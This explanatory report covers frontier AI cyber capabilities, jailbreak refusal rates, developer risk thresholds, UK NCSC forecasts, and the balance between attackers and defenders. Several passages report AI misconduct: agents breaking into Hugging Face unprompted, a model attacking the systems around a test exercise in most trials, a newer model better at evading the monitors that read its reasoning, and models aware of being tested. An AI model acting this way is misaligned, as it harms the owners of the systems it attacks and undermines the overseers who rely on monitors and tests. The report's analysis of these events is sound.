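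OpenAI also rates GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model it released to selected customers in November, as Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If only 60–70% of ExploitGym's flaws are exploitable, as its creators say, GPT-6 Cyber exploited roughly 70–80% of the exploitable ones. It also produced 948 Linux exploits, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 with the same software.

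### From a rating to a release

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it believes its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would produce at least one success almost 60% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the tests leave out the separate classifiers that look for misuse in the released product, so real misuse should be harder than this suggests.

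The safeguards also have to stop a model from attacking anything it wasn't asked to attack. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to attack the systems around an exercise instead of solving it. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show.

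Newer models don't always have better safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 less resistant to some jailbreaks and had to adjust which requests the model refuses. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

Other developers use different thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps attackers enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale". In November 2025, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier alert threshold but not the main one. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, although the company tested its models' hacking abilities. Both companies have released much stronger models since then, so these positions are a poor guide to the danger their current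 models pose.

Google's threshold is based on expected harm, whereas OpenAI's Critical conditions concern only what a model can do. Expected harm depends partly on who uses a model and how well their victims defend themselves, so a model could cross Google's threshold without becoming more capable.

### What governments expect by 2028

On the NCSC's probability scale, "unlikely" means 25–35%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

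Most of the judgements below come from the NCSC's annual review of November 2026, including its AI chapter, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports several of the others. The judgement about old technology dates from June and appears in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A separate NCSC assessment of AI and intrusion also looks ahead to 2028.

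| Judgement | Wording |
|---|---|
| AI will multiply what attackers can do | Almost certain |
| AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient, and let them work at larger scale | Highly likely |
| Someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely |
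| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely |
| AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals | Unlikely |

The judgement about ransomware is narrower than the headlines about it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) announces that the UK is "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", but the assessors' term, "highly likely", leaves a 10–20% chance that the attack they describe won't happen. The judgement could also come true without autonomous intrusion, for example if a criminal broke into a water company by hand and then used malware that relies on a language model for one small task. If an AI agent broke into the same company alone and quietly copied its plans, that wouldn't count, because it wouldn't be ransomware.

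The NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, also warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't on the NCSC's probability scale, so the warning is harder to check than the formal judgements. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes him attributing the risk to AI's ability to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at enormous scale, rather than to AI inventing new ways to attack. Horne considered China the country best placed to use AI against Britain's infrastructure.

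The NCSC's response to Zero Energy a month later gave advice rather than a new forecast. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes frontier models' progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations", and Constantin reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had used similar language in June, warning in an alert that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence and adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months." In the US, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation, also considers attack and defence together. It has a separate chapter on the new threats that arise when organisations deploy AI systems themselves.

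### How earlier forecasts have fared

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | The most serious UK incidents more than doubled in the year to August 2025, but total reports fell | Unknown, because nobody can count the attacks that would have happened without AI |
| NCSC, 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" before 2027 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with no human directing them | Too slow by more than five months, if an accident counts |
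| AISI, November 2025: the cyber time horizon doubles every 8 months | Three months later, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months | Too slow: over a year, it gives about half the growth |
| AISI, 2026: Zero Energy will go unsolved "for a lot longer" | Two models solved it the first time AISI used it | Too slow, by an unknown amount |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: AI will transform cyber operations within months | Software makers issued patches at record rates, but experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation by early November | Too vague to score |

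The NCSC's 2025 forecast is the most relevant to autonomous intrusion and the hardest to grade. The NCSC expected that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. In known attacks by criminals and spies, people did still choose the targets and supervise the agents. The agents at Hugging Face, however, needed no such supervision. The NCSC therefore probably predicted attackers' behaviour correctly but underestimated the technology.

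Even if the Hugging Face case counts as a miss, it doesn't show that the assessors reasoned badly, because events with a probability of 25–35% should happen about three times in ten. If many of the events they rated "unlikely" were happening, that would be much stronger evidence that they underestimate AI.

AISI has a clearer pattern of underestimating progress. According to Thesis9, it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. Shanklin reports that AISI was surprised by progress on Zero Energy, which it had designed to remain difficult. A forecaster whose errors are nearly all underestimates should expect to underestimate again and adjust for it.

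Forecasters clearly underestimated what models could do on tests, where testers can tell within days that a prediction has failed. Nobody has shown that forecasters also underestimated the number or severity of attacks, so it would be a mistake to raise every forecast of harm by the amount that capability forecasts fell short.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. In Martin's account of Chismon's reasoning, an attacker gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, and AI agents are good at working towards clear signals. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet week could mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder got in unnoticed.

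Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an attacker's agent fails at Marlow Pumps, it can usually try something else. If Marlow's own agent wrongly blocks the remote-access system, it locks out staff who work from home and causes the disruption it was supposed to prevent. Chismon argues that a person therefore has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it. He recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging other jobs partly by how predictable and reversible they are.

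The NCSC was more optimistic in its annual review six weeks later. It expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they run the network and can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. Marlow's staff can check their own records to see how their network is set up, which an intruder has to work out from the inside.

Chismon and the review differ mostly in emphasis. Defenders have the better position, but attackers can currently make fuller use of AI. The review adds that the defenders' advantage is "not a given" and requires investment and discipline, while Chismon's main point is that companies can't yet safely hand their defence over to agents.

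Chismon's argument also applies to some defensive jobs much more than others. Defenders looking for flaws get the same clear signal as attackers when a program crashes. Martin reports that Project DROMOS, a four-week pilot in which AI searched British government networks for weaknesses, expanded into live systems and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. Writing a fix is harder to automate, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Installing the fix and responding to an intruder are the hardest to automate, because both can interrupt the business.

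To find out how much of that work agents can do, the government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of making such agents safe, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it.

### Whether skill is what limits attacks

Attacks may not increase much, even if AI helps attackers more than defenders, if attackers are limited by something other than skill. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with an exploited public-facing application, phishing, a misused account or an exploited remote service. Attackers who succeed with these familiar methods have little use for a model that can do original research.

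Attackers may also be limited by the time they spend on work other than breaking in. Suppose a ransomware gang spends 100 hours on each victim, 60 of them breaking in and 40 negotiating and laundering the money. If AI did all the breaking in, the gang could attack two and a half times as many victims. A better hacking model would not increase that number further until the gang had also automated the negotiating and laundering.

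This argument is weaker for states. Horne attributed three-quarters of recent attacks on UK critical infrastructure to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly. Some states clearly have both the motive and the organisation. The UK and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the NCSC said could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had worked. A more capable agent could let an attacker that already has the motive succeed where it would otherwise have failed.

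The number of patches shows that defenders are finding and fixing flaws much faster, but they may not be safer, because many organisations install patches slowly and attackers can use a published patch to build an exploit. More patches could therefore reduce risk at organisations that update quickly and increase it at those that don't.

The NCSC's annual reviews provide a rough count of attacks:

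| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6% in 2026, but incidents needing support fell by 21% and nationally significant ones by 61%. These figures are hard to reconcile with a large AI-driven surge in serious attacks on Britain before September 2026, though the NCSC knows only about incidents that victims report or its staff detect.

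Its figures are also hard to combine. Computer Weekly reports that the agency managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" between January and May 2026, which would be well over half of the 337 for the full year. Either an unusually large share of serious incidents fell in those five months, or the two counts use different definitions.

Counting incidents also hides how much they differ in harm. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a single attack in 2025. If AI led to a few more attacks of that size, the total harm could rise sharply while the number of incidents hardly changed.

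Patching reached a record high in summer 2026 without a matching rise in attacks, and there are several possible explanations. Defenders may be fixing flaws before attackers can use them. Attackers may already have enough easy targets, or they may have lacked access to the best models, which developers monitor and restrict.

If access is the main limit, attacks should increase as open-weight models approach Astra's level, which could happen in early 2027. Since September, the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in attacks using agents. This gives the explanation some support, because the attackers often used cheap open-weight models. But some of them may have used agents for attacks they would have carried out anyway, in which case total attacks would rise much less than attacks involving AI.
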